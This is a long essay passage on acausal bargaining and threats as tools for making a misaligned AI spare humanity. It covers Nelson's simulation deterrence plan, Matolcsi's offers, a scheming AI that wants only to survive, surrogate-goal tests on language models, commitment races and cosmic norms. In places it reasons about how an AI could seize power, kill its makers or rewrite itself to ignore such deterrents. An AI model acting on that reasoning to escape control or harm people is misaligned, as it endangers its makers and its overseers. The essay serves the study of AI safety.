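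Refusing can be Bob's better policy even if Alice can't predict him perfectly. Suppose she and others like her always threaten people who would give in. Refusing costs Bob $1,000 each time he is threatened, so it is better as long as he is threatened less than 40% as often as he would be if he gave in.

Bob can also give in some of the time. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* takes this idea from the problem of dividing $10, where one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If a fair share is $5 and the proposer offers $4, the other player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would bring. If Bob gives in to 20% of threats, Alice breaks even on average, because 0.2 × $400 − 0.8 × $100 is zero. If he gives in slightly less often, she expects to lose by threatening him.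 If somebody threatens him regardless, he loses about $880 on average instead of $1,000.

### Threateners that refusal does not deter

Refusing protects Bob only if it changes what Alice does. If she would run the advertisements whatever he did, he should ignore her, since giving in wouldn't stop her. The case is harder if she would spare him for giving in, but would make her threat and carry it out even when certain he will refuse, because giving in would then save him $600.

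This Alice is like a boulder rolling towards a car, which any sensible driver would swerve to avoid. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* pointed out that agents therefore have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Alice could alter her own mind so that she can't notice a refusal, or send an employee with no authority to negotiate. The reply was that an LDT agent swerves for natural boulders but not for boulders that somebody set rolling to make people swerve. An agent that disables its own judgment and collects the money later has still responded to incentives.

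That works if the target can tell the two apart. If Bob can't, his best policy depends on how many there are of each. Let *n* be the number of people who would threaten him whatever his policy, and *k* the number who would disable their judgment only if he gave in to such people. Giving in costs him $400 × (*n* + *k*). Refusing costs him $1,000 × *n*, because the imitators then don't threaten him. Refusing is better if *k* is more than 1.5 times *n*.

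In his 2022 essay, Soares allows that an LDT agent could give in to a threatener who really is insensitive to its response, provided nobody else it might meet would then have a reason to "lobotomize themselves" and hide the evidence. He expects such imitators to be common, but calls this a strong guess. Nobody has data on these agents.

Another commenter doubted that being updateless prevents threats, because threateners can reason the same way. Each side wants a policy that ignores what the other does, so that the threatener gives up or the target gives in. Decision theory alone doesn't settle which side succeeds. Targets might have an advantage if they cooperated with each other, but the commenter saw possible advantages for threateners too.

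### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

In Nelson's 2007 plan, people in 2040 either build a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer to do this, which would kill everyone.

Nelson proposed to make a public promise. If the friendly AI arrived, he would wait until about 2050 and ask it to make a copy of the rogue AI, with the same goals and observations the original would have had. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it relented and rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish by some harmless method. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read about the promise and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

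The philosopher Adam Elga had already considered a human version, in which the villain Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that Elga concluded a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in real life. On the same blog, Nelson admitted that his own plan would not move any human, but thought it might move an AI. In one of his models, the AI gets a value of 1 by seizing everything and 0.999 by seizing power but leaving people free. It gets nothing if it seizes everything in a simulation, so it should leave people free if it thinks the chance of being in one is above 0.1%.

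Nelson also drafted an "Open Promise" that left the details to the friendly AI. The AI would look for the promise that would have helped most if people had made it beforehand, and people would then act as though they had made it. The promise could use at most about one part in 100,000 of their resources. It had to bring a comparable benefit, such as lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%.

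By the definition above, Nelson's plan is closer to an offer, although he called switching off the copy a punishment. The rogue AI cares only about its calculation. If Nelson had ignored the rogue AI, the friendly AI's world would have contained no copy and nobody there would have done the calculation, so switching the copy off leaves the rogue AI no worse off. Some people who discussed the plan later described it as cooperation between the rogue AI and the friendly one.

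One objection was that the rogue AI could commit first, by rewriting itself before looking at the outside world so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that it had already committed and that the threat had no effect. Nelson replied that his plan would certainly fail if every AI changed itself to ignore threats from every agent, including irrational ones, and if every simulation of this kind counted as a threat. He asked why anyone should believe either condition, and whether the critic had a definition of "threat" in mind.

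Another participant calculated when the AI would benefit from the rewrite. Suppose the AI is 99% likely to finish its calculation if it takes the Earth and 98% likely if it doesn't. An AI that has rewritten itself always takes the Earth, so it succeeds only if it is real. The rewrite therefore helps only if the AI is more than about 99% sure that it is real. This assumes that the simulators would make the copy and switch it off even though they knew about the rewrite. If they wouldn't, the AI loses nothing by ignoring a threat, but it misses the reward if it ignores an offer.

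Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) includes among its possible failures an AI that regards his plan as "coercion" and has a policy of ignoring coercion or retaliating against it. His 2007 list had an even less cooperative AI, whose goals forbid it to let anyone influence it through punishments or rewards. Matolcsi's offer would fail with that AI too.

### Soares's reply to a similar plan

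In a dialogue in Soares's essay, someone suggests a harsher plan for an AI that cares only about its own sensory readings, which can give it a reward between 0 and 1. In the few worlds where humans survive by luck, they would run a huge number of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to each one that betrays its makers.

Soares answers that this is a threat "in the technical sense", because the humans would be using resources to make things worse for the AI in the hope of changing what it does. An AI that gives in to threats will get more of them and end up with many copies that average a reward of 0.5, while an AI that doesn't give in will very likely have a single copy with a reward of 1, because nobody will bother to make the others.

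When the other speaker protests that the threat might work, Soares replies that it will fail if the humans make it for that reason. To influence an LDT agent, they would have to carry out the threat even when certain that it would achieve nothing. But if they would do that for no reason, their behaviour doesn't depend on the AI's policy, and the AI might as well ignore them. Soares is less sure about creatures that evolved to take revenge whether or not it helps, but he suspects the AI would refuse them too, since otherwise others would pretend to be like them.

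Matolcsi agrees, mainly on moral grounds, that nobody should threaten AIs. He says in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that his proposal contains no threats. The offer of ten planets is clearly not a threat, since an AI that refuses it has no fewer planets than if nobody had made it. Other parts of the proposal are harder to classify.

### Withheld gifts and switched-off AIs

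Matolcsi would give a small server as a gift even to an AI that fails his test, but he might withhold it from one that created a miserable being to find out whether it was in a simulation. He says this would not be a punishment. If the baseline is what he usually gives, withholding the server is a threat, like the drug dealer's. If the baseline is what the AI is entitled to, he is only declining to make a gift, since nobody owes it a server. Under the definition used here, the baseline is what he would have done without any wish to influence the AI. If he would have given it the server anyway, withholding it makes the AI worse off than if he had ignored its conduct, so he is making a small threat.

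If simulators tell an AI they created to behave or be switched off, whether that is a threat depends on the baseline. It is a threat if the baseline is that they create the AI and leave it running. But if they had no interest in influencing such AIs, they would not have created this one. Compared with never existing, an AI that has had a short life worth living has lost nothing. If its life was miserable, it is worse off than if it had never existed, and creating it to influence other AIs is a threat on either baseline. Matolcsi objects morally to creating such AIs. He also thinks one of them might see the creation of others like it as a threat and refuse to give in.

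The hardest case is Matolcsi's offer to an AI that wants only to survive. In a test, such an AI has a 100% chance of surviving if it hands over power, 50% if it spares people and at most 25% if it harms them. He leaves it some chance even if it harms people because he wants every AI to benefit from having been created, partly so that nobody can call the arrangement a threat.

If the baseline is that the simulators never create the AI, all three chances of survival are offers, because any chance is better than none. If the baseline is the server that Matolcsi gives other AIs, the 50% and 25% chances are threats. If AIs like this one normally get a 25% chance whatever they do, the higher chances are rewards for good conduct.

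How the AI values its copies also matters. The table uses the earlier example of nine tests for every real takeover and compares the ten copies with a world where nobody runs tests.

| What the AI does | Copies expected to survive | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No tests exist | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Harms people | At most 3.25 of 10 | At most 32.5% |
| Spares people | 5.5 of 10 | 55% |
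| Hands over power | At least 9 of 10 | At least 90% |

An AI that wants as many surviving copies as possible gains from the tests whatever it does, so for this AI they are an offer. An AI that wants to maximize its own chance of survival, whichever copy it is, may lose from the tests even if it complies fully. It would be better off if simulators expected it to ignore the tests and therefore didn't run any. By the reputation test, Matolcsi is extorting this second AI, which resembles the one in Soares's dialogue. To be sure of making an offer, simulators would have to guarantee every copy's survival and reward good conduct with something else.

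### Whether rewards are safer

Someone who offers a reward has to deliver it when the AI complies, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only when the AI refuses. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 AIs would comply with either. Rewarding them with ten planets each would take 9,000 planets. If punishing an AI takes one planet's worth of resources, punishing the 100 that refuse would take only 100 planets' worth, and the threat would take nothing if every AI complied. This makes threats tempting to anyone who thinks they will work, but the calculation assumes that AIs comply equally with both. An LDT agent that refuses threats would still accept a reward that leaves it better off.

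If humans reward only AIs that take over and then behave well, they also give an AI that might have let its makers correct it a reason to take over instead. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for capable AIs that choose not to scheme in a test and let training align them. The simulators will save a copy of such an AI from before training changed its values, revive that copy outside the test, and reward it at least as well as an AI that takes over and hands power to an aligned successor.

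A worse case would be an AI that has no use for the Earth's matter and endangers people only because someone might reward it for sparing them. This AI is like the neighbour who plays loud music to collect $10. Agents offering rewards would do better to be known for refusing such AIs and rewarding only those that would have killed people for reasons unrelated to the reward. They would then have to predict an AI's motives as well as its conduct.

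The market can also expose the payers to extortion. A civilization that would give 1,000 planets to save an Earth has revealed how much it cares about people in other worlds. A third party could demand planets from it and threaten to offer the AI a reward for killing its creators. The third party need not care about the creators. It would have to pay the AI only if the civilization refused its demand, and the creators would then die to protect the third party's reputation for carrying out threats. An AI that responds to rewards from distant agents faces a similar risk, because those agents can also threaten to work against its goals.

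People disagree about how serious extortion between worlds would be. In one online discussion, a participant worried that misaligned AIs would compete with humanity to manipulate vulnerable AIs in other universes, and might do more harm that way than in their own. Another guessed that extorters would get no more than 5% of usable resources, while the gains from trade might be worth 10% of the value of our universe. The second participant was "wildly uncertain" about both figures, but thought carrying out threats was mostly a waste of resources.

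### Commitment races

If ignoring the other side is an advantage, an agent has a reason to commit before it learns what the other side has done. In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting contest a commitment race. The game of Chicken shows how it can go wrong. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, each gets −9.

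A player who visibly commits to daring can expect the other to swerve, since swerving then yields 1 and crashing yields −9. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they crash. Agents in separate worlds have no shared timeline, so the one that commits "first" is the one that settles its policy without working out the other's. This means an agent can gain by thinking less, and its reason to commit is strongest when it understands least.

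The rogue AI that rewrites itself before looking at the outside world is making this kind of move. Matolcsi's proposal also requires the AI to bind itself early in its development. He asks only that it leave people alone, but an AI that learned to make permanent promises to possible simulators that early could make more harmful promises to someone else.

One suggested remedy is for an agent to commit early to a procedure without yet choosing specific commitments. Once it understands what a reasonable way of making commitments would have been, it will act as though it had followed that method from the start. The proposer thought this would probably work in practice, though not obviously. It gives an agent no reason to hurry, but two agents might still reach incompatible views of what was reasonable, and each might then refuse to back down.

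### Surrogate goals

Other remedies are meant to limit the harm when a target refuses and the threat is carried out, rather than to prevent threats. Tobias Baumann proposed one in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice is afraid that Bob will threaten to kill her, so she changes her goals to care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now get what he wants by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

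In the advertising case, Bob could have an AI negotiate for him and make it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements. Suppose the AI gives in to either threat 60% of the time. Alice then expects to gain 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $100, or $200, whichever threat she makes. Bob expects to lose $640 if she threatens to run the advertisements, but only $240 if she threatens to burn the money, because burning it does him no harm. The AI could give Alice a reason to prefer threatening to burn the money by giving in to threats about advertisements only 59% of the time, which lowers her expected gain from them to $195.

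Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, such as one in which a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spread rumours about the restaurant or to burn its own money. A model with a good surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat. It should also ignore pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

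Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked best, and a method with three separate prompts worked almost as well. The model first decides whether the threat is about burning money. If so, a second prompt has it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and a third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, has it respond. This method also had the fewest side effects: in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

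The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they only had to choose between giving in and refusing. A real threatener would also have to believe that the AI cared about the burning money. An agent in another world can't run such tests, so it would have to infer the AI's surrogate goal along with the rest of its policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have played, so they can accept it without agreeing on what the outcome would have been.

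Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this works in Chicken. They give Player 2 an extra option, to concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they write will determine what they do.

| What they write (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
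|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

Every payoff under the agreement is half the ordinary one plus 2.5. Since this changes only the scale, the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In either game, Player 1 should dare only if the chance that Player 2 dares is below 1 in 6. If both play under the agreement as they would have without it, neither can end up worse off.

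DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the idea to programs that can read each other's code. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), they define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the programs that leaves every player at least as well off, whichever programs they started with. They construct such changes through "renegotiation", in which the programs replace a bad outcome with one that is better for both. In ordinary Chicken, for example, two programs about to crash could each check that the other would renegotiate and hold the lottery instead, so that each got −2 rather than −9.

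That helps if the players would have submitted the same programs anyway. But if renegotiation makes only the crash less harmful, daring becomes less dangerous. Player 1 should then dare whenever the chance that Player 2 dares is below 40%, so clashes may become more common. The agreement in the table avoids this by improving the other outcomes too.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on what the players write. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in nearly every game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

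Agents in separate worlds can't sign agreements or hand anything over. They could reward each other by devoting resources at home to each other's goals, but each would have to predict that the other had adopted a matching scheme. A surrogate goal, which redirects threats toward something less harmful, requires less of the other side, which only has to find the substitute threat as useful as the original. For example, a civilization that cares about people in lost worlds could have its negotiators treat a threat to burn ten planets as seriously as a threat to have those people killed. It would still lose resources whenever it gave in, but refusing would no longer get anyone killed.

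## Shunning those who betray the weak, and norms shared across worlds

In the bargains described so far, agents trade for a specific outcome. Matolcsi's humans, for example, give up planets because they want people like themselves to go on living. Ordinary reputation has broader effects. A shopkeeper who cheats a blind customer can lose the business of people who never met that customer, because they don't like dealing with a cheat. An AI whose policy was to destroy weaker parties might likewise get worse terms from everyone it dealt with, including agents with no interest in humans.

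Shunning is easier to carry out than a purchase, because an agent only has to turn down deals it could have made. It doesn't have to find planets to give away or work out what a paperclip maximizer wants. Shunning also isn't a threat, because it leaves the AI no worse off than if the agent had ignored it.

Powerful agents have little reason to shun a betrayer out of fear of being betrayed next, which is the obvious motive for shunning. The alien superintelligence in Soares's password example knows that the AI won't cheat it, so it would refuse to deal with the AI only if it objected to what the AI did to humans or expected to gain from a general rule protecting the weak.

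### Half a universe or one planet

Soares expects few wealthy agents to punish an AI for exploiting the helpless, and he doubts that those few would have enough to offer it. The AI in his example gains half of the reachable universe by cheating its makers, so the agents who shun it would have to withhold deals worth more than that.

The comparison changes if the AI only has to give up a planet or accept a short delay. Let *T* be the value of all the trade it can expect, as a share of the reachable universe, and let *w* be the share of that value it would lose by killing its makers. It spares them if *w* × *T* > *c*. For *T*, the table uses the earlier guess that gains from trade between worlds might be worth 10% of our universe, which is very uncertain but gives a sense of scale. The table takes the values of *c* from earlier sections and assumes that the shunners can tell what the AI's policy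 is.

| What the AI gives up by sparing its makers | Share of its trade that must be with shunners |
|---|---|
| Half of the reachable universe | Impossible (five times all its trade) |
| A year's delay, rivals expanding (Matolcsi's bound) | 1 part in 10 million |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 1 part in 500 million |
| A month's delay, no rivals | 1 part in 6 billion |
| One planet | 1 part in 2 × 10^20 |

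On these figures, Soares is right about half a universe, because the AI could lose every trading partner and still gain overall. But very few shunners would be enough to outweigh a year's delay. If trade were worth only a thousandth of a universe, the required shares of shunners would be a hundred times larger, but one part in 5 million would still be enough for a year's delay without rivals.

With shares this small, agents who prefer the opposite policy also matter. An AI that kills its makers can start expanding sooner, so it has slightly more to trade. It also leaves nobody who might build a rival. If agents who value these things account for more of its trade than the shunners do, its reputation gives it a reason to kill. Neither Soares's guess that few wealthy agents object to exploitation nor the fact that some humans would object can settle a question about one part in 500 million.

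Soares also argues that friendly agents elsewhere would achieve more by using their resources differently. It takes the fewest resources to make paperclips in a universe that a paperclip maximizer already runs, and to support a flourishing civilization in one where the AI is aligned. This is a stronger objection to making paperclips in exchange for the creators' survival than to shunning, which doesn't involve making any.

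Shunners lose whatever they would have gained from the deals they refuse. This loss could be very small if every agent took part. If each refused slightly more than one deal in 500 million, chosen at random, the AI would lose more than it gained by avoiding a year's delay. But each agent would do better by refusing none and leaving the shunning to others, so a self-interested agent needs another reason to take part.

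### The chain argument

An agent might support a rule protecting the weak because it may turn out to be weak itself. Few agents can be sure that no other agent is stronger, so nearly all of them might favour the rule. Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017, first published about five years earlier) presents this reasoning as a negotiation.

In the story, an AI called 9-tsiak wakes up 2.3 billion years ago. The universe is already very old, so 9-tsiak concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence and that an older one would have an unbeatable lead. It decides to negotiate its surrender in advance, so it simulates the oldest superintelligence and threatens it with weapons that would ruin whole regions of space. The simulated "Older Brother" replies that it is frightened too. Older Brother is the oldest by assumption, but it could not have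 known this when it woke, so it spent its first moments negotiating a surrender to an even older superintelligence.

Older Brother describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, each with a civilization at about the same stage. An AI that wakes in one can't tell whether the other has already produced an AI, because the news could take a thousand years to arrive. Suppose each AI promises to protect the other's values if it turns out to be stronger. Each then goes from a 50% chance of annihilation to near certainty that its values will survive, in return for giving the other some help.

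Older Brother can't pursue its goals if somebody destroys the species that would have built it, so it also demands that 9-tsiak spare every species that might one day build a superintelligence. 9-tsiak agrees, and promises to hide its activities from those species as well. At the end of the story, an AI in the year 2114 hints that this is why humans have never seen aliens.

Older Brother backs this demand by promising to destroy any AI that hasn't made the same commitment. An AI that refuses to give in to threats would ignore this one. One reader objected that AIs might do best to make peace with one another and conquer everybody else, much as firms collude to keep new competitors out of a market. The reader argued that an AI considering the demand already exists, as does every other AI that could harm it, while a species destroyed early enough never produces anyone to retaliate.

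Another reader's comment shows why humans would do badly in such an arrangement. The terms that two AIs reach depend on what each could destroy. If the weaker one could ruin 99% of the stronger one's star systems, they might divide everything equally. If the weaker one couldn't destroy even its own systems, the stronger one could take them. People who have lost control of their planet can't destroy anything the AI needs, so bargaining gets them nothing, and they have to hope for a rule that covers parties who can't fight back.

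The bargain is also worth less to an AI that values every planet equally. A third reader pointed out that such an AI would rather have a 50.001% chance of the whole universe than be certain of half. If it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker party, it should expect to lose as much as it gains from a rule that the strong must leave the weak one planet. It would gain from a rule that the strong must leave the weak whatever they already hold, if it expected to give up little and might later have a great deal to protect. For example, it would leave humans a planet, and a stronger AI might one day leave it many galaxies.

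### If the AI expects to be the strongest

Suppose a stronger agent would let the AI keep everything if it had spared its makers and take everything if it hadn't. By Matolcsi's bound, an AI with expanding rivals loses about one part in 100 million of what it could reach if it is delayed by a year. It should therefore spare its makers if its chance of meeting such an agent is above one in 100 million, which is true even if it is 99.9999% sure it never will.

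However, the stronger agent must exist, reach the AI, know how the AI treated its makers, and care enough to act. If an agent that overpowered the AI had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the last two conditions, the AI's chance of being overpowered would have to be above one in 100,000 for this risk to justify sparing them.

That chance may be lower than the story implies. One reader expected a new AI to use up easy improvements quickly and then grow only as fast as it could reach new stars. A head start of a few million years would then matter less than location, and AIs that met would often be near equals. Agents in worlds the AI can never reach can't overpower it unless they are simulating it. The chain argument therefore applies mainly to neighbours in the same universe and to simulators.

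An AI might also discover that it is the strongest, for example by surveying the space around it and finding nobody. If it updates on this discovery, it no longer needs the rule. An updateless AI would follow the rule anyway, for the same reason that it pays the counterfactual mugger. Other AIs would have to commit to the rule before learning whether they are the strongest, as 9-tsiak does moments after it wakes.

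### Whom the rule protects

AIs that want protection for themselves could agree to spare only other superintelligences. This would exclude humans and require the AIs to give up less than sparing everyone would. But such an agreement is risky for an AI that doesn't know how far above it the strongest minds are. To a sufficiently advanced mind, the AI might seem as simple as a human seems to the AI. This gives it some reason to support a rule that also covers much weaker minds.

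The more kinds of life a rule covers, the more the AI must give up. If the rule covers every living thing, leaving the Earth alone protects its ants as well as its people, but the AI must also leave every other inhabited planet alone. If one planet in a thousand had microbes on it, the AI would give up a thousandth of everything it could reach. That is 5 million times what it would lose from a year's delay if it had no rivals. Older Brother's rule could also require the AI to give up a great deal, since it covers any star system where a sentient species might evolve. And if a broad rule protects only those who follow it, humans may not qualify, because they destroy anthills whenever they want to build something.

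An AI would give up the least under a rule that protected only its makers, since it has just one set of them. But the reasoning in the story doesn't support this rule, because Older Brother wants to protect species that haven't yet built a superintelligence, and an AI's makers already have. An AI might favor the rule if it planned to build a more capable successor, because it would then be a maker in the successor's power. It would probably prefer to give the successor its own goals, though, and if it succeeded, it wouldn't need the rule.

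### Norms found by reasoning

Critch argued in 2023 that a civilization should start by working out what agents across many worlds would broadly value, rather than by bargaining with individual civilizations. If it produces what they value, many of them will reward it simultaneously. These agents could also agree on rules, such as one against harming bystanders, and could refuse certain kinds of trade. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy".

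Civilizations could arrive at such rules without exchanging messages. Each would ask which rules would win support from civilizations reflecting on the same question, and would then support those rules itself. Critch argues that this reasoning, though it sounds circular, can reach a conclusion in the same way as Payor's lemma. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly like this.

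Critch's main candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries. Cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders are all boundaries in his sense, and respecting one means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Most people feel that a rule against entering someone's home without permission matters more than a rule about keeping up with fashion, and Critch thinks this is because the first rule protects a boundary. The norm would also require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

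An AI that killed its makers would violate this norm even if nobody elsewhere cared about humans in particular. But Critch postpones the argument that boundaries are this fundamental, so the norm rests mostly on the intuition that the home matters more than the fashion. He also strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. Humans already know many of them and still treat one another badly. He tells readers hoping for a solution to AI safety that his argument doesn't provide one.

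A commenter argued that an all-powerful agent that knows its position has little to gain from norms against crushing people, though agents that others could crush would gladly accept them. Uncertainty about who is strongest reduces this problem, but the commenter saw no reason for it to cancel the advantage of power exactly. Any shared norms would then give more weight to what powerful agents want. Like the chain argument, Critch's proposal is therefore least persuasive to an AI that is sure of its strength.

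### The cosmic host

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers who might set norms at the largest scale. He defines the cosmic host as an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the simulators of our world, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists because one could exist in so many ways.

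The host could influence places it can't reach in the same way that acausal traders do. Bostrom adds that a member of the host who doesn't care about the people affected might still want an AI to behave well, because another member is modelling the AI and would act differently depending on how the AI behaves.

Bostrom argues that humans have both moral and self-interested reasons to build AIs that respect the host's norms. This advice about what to build leaves open whether the norms would protect an AI's makers. In notes from 2022, he suggested people might also want their AI to look after them in their old age, and remarked that a little might go a long way.

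Some of his other points suggest that protection is less likely. The host might consist mostly of misaligned AIs, and its norms might give more weight to members with more power or resources. If nearly all alignment failures produced AIs with the same goal, such a host might even prefer that humans fail at alignment too.

Bostrom also points out that self-interested reasons for following norms can depend on ignorance and may disappear as people learn more about their own position. He is describing a later, better-informed humanity, but an AI that discovered it was the strongest would be in the same situation. He expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms as far as doing so serves their interests. They would need moral motives to go further.

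*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, lists what Bostrom must assume. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some shared sense, able to coordinate over enormous distances, and concerned about the cosmos as a whole. Their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing, it is domination, and it doesn't protect the weak from whoever is strongest.

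Physical contact between civilizations might not help an AI's makers much either. According to the critique, civilizations that meet at the edges of their territories may be able to agree only on what they can verify there. An AI would have dealt with its makers deep inside its territory, perhaps millions of years earlier. Civilizations that never meet would have to model one another, and the norms they reached would be weak if their minds were very different.

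People who try to work out these norms arrive at different ones. The critique proposes a minimal set, which includes holding accurate beliefs, giving moral weight to every being that can be wronged, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, and avoiding irreversible steps. The set doesn't include consent, so an AI following it might take a planet without permission if doing so prevented enough suffering elsewhere. Critch's norm would forbid that. Since human writers with similar backgrounds disagree about these norms, alien minds seem unlikely to converge on a detailed code.

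### Cooperation that nobody checks

In evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, an agent helps others because its own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are making similar choices. It can't profit by cheating, because a decision to cheat would be evidence that the others were cheating too. Unlike acausal trade, where an agent helps because the other side will respond to its policy, ECL doesn't require anyone to predict a particular partner. Oesterheld proposed it in 2017 under another name, as an extension of Hofstadter's letter game.

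An agent can have only slight evidence about any one distant agent and still be confident that its choice matches the choices of many of them. A small, independent chance of matching each one is sufficient if there are enough of them. Similarly, if a box holds a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains roughly a thousand blue balls.

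A larger world makes the total more predictable, but it doesn't increase the AI's return on what it gives up, because other AIs that choose as it does are giving up planets too. The condition for sparing is still *m* × *s* × *R* > *c*. The sensitivity, *s*, now measures how much more likely distant agents are to help the AI's goals if the AI spares its makers than if it doesn't.

Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, suggests that an AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone. This would happen only if some distant agents valued the survival of civilizations like ours above the other things they could get for the same resources. A paperclip maximizer would gain from evidence that agents who care about its makers are making paperclips, but not from evidence that other paperclip maximizers are sparing their makers, since that doesn't produce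 any paperclips.

An AI that has taken over and a civilization that solved alignment have both won. Each controls a great deal and could easily do a little for values that lost in its own world. Each would also benefit if winners elsewhere did the same for values like its own. An AI deciding whether winners should help losers might therefore treat its own decision as evidence of what the civilization decided.

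Their minds may still be too different. Finnveden thinks human choices are probably weaker evidence about distant misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, because AIs differ more from us in how they think and in the decisions they face. The same differences would make an AI's choices weaker evidence about civilizations like ours.

Finnveden guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his own. If this also held between AIs and civilizations, and an AI's choice were nearly conclusive evidence about AIs like itself, *s* would be about 0.1. That is just above the 0.09 needed to give the AI a reason to spare anyone in the earlier example, where alignment succeeds in 10% of worlds and each successful civilization offers 100 planets.

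A civilization's motives could lower the figure further. If it helps AIs out of love for the people in lost worlds, its decision has little to do with an AI's calculation about similar agents. Learning what that civilization does can also remove an EDT agent's reason to cooperate, as in the earlier case where the AI worked out what the rulers had done. Finnveden adds that AIs may not, by default, care about distant worlds or find ECL convincing.

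However, the AI could serve the wishes of some agents and receive help from others. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Alice should help Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers, because this suggests that Bob is also helping the person whose choice is evidence about his, who is Alice. If she helped Bob instead, this would suggest that Bob is helping Charlie, which doesn't benefit her. An AI might similarly spare people for the sake of one civilization and gain from the choices of others, as long as the links eventually led back to its own goals.

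Agents that want to cooperate must also settle on what cooperating means, although their options may be very different. In 2023, Johannes Treutlein modelled how they might find a compromise. Supporters of ECL suggest that each agent could commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone taking part. How an AI should treat its makers would then depend on how much those values favoured spending resources on them rather than on something else. Some researchers think agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant in practice.

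*What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes a bargain, which it calls half-baked, that combines ECL with cosmic norms. Humans would build an AI that respects the norms, and the AI would preserve humans in return. For this to work, the AI would have to treat its conduct towards its makers as evidence about similar AIs elsewhere, remain uncertain enough for that evidence to matter, and care about the whole universe. An AI that had already taken control might fail any of these conditions.

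### Testing the testers

Agents who want to favour those who treat others well need a way to identify them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a version of this problem in 2018, when he asked which misaligned AIs humans could be content to leave in charge. In one of his examples, a civilization that faces a 10% risk of extinction simulates evolution and hands its world to the beings that emerge. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap homes. But a selfish civilization could keep its own world and receive another, so Christiano would first test whether the simulated beings would have handed over their own world in the same situation.

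A commenter pointed out that this test is too easy, because a civilization that would hand control to anybody would pass it, and control might then go to someone terrible. The test must also check whether the simulated beings would apply a similar test to their own successors. The commenter pictured a network in which each civilization passes control to others until it reaches one that solves alignment or dies out. One strategy is to form a club whose members pass control almost entirely to one another and can recognise fellow members without simulating them in detail.

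Under Christiano's version of the rule, the simulators would release the simulated people with a probability equal to their estimate of the chance that those people would follow the same rule. He didn't think this would be very hard to estimate, because the simulators could run small groups many times and show them faked results of experiments that would take too much computing to simulate. The commenter replied that the simulators would still have to predict how an alien society would behave in a situation nobody had simulated, which might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

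Shunning could use the same kind of test. An agent would pass only if it spared the weak and refused to trade with anyone who failed it. Agents could then no longer leave the shunning to others, because any agent that kept trading with killers would fail the test and be shunned too.

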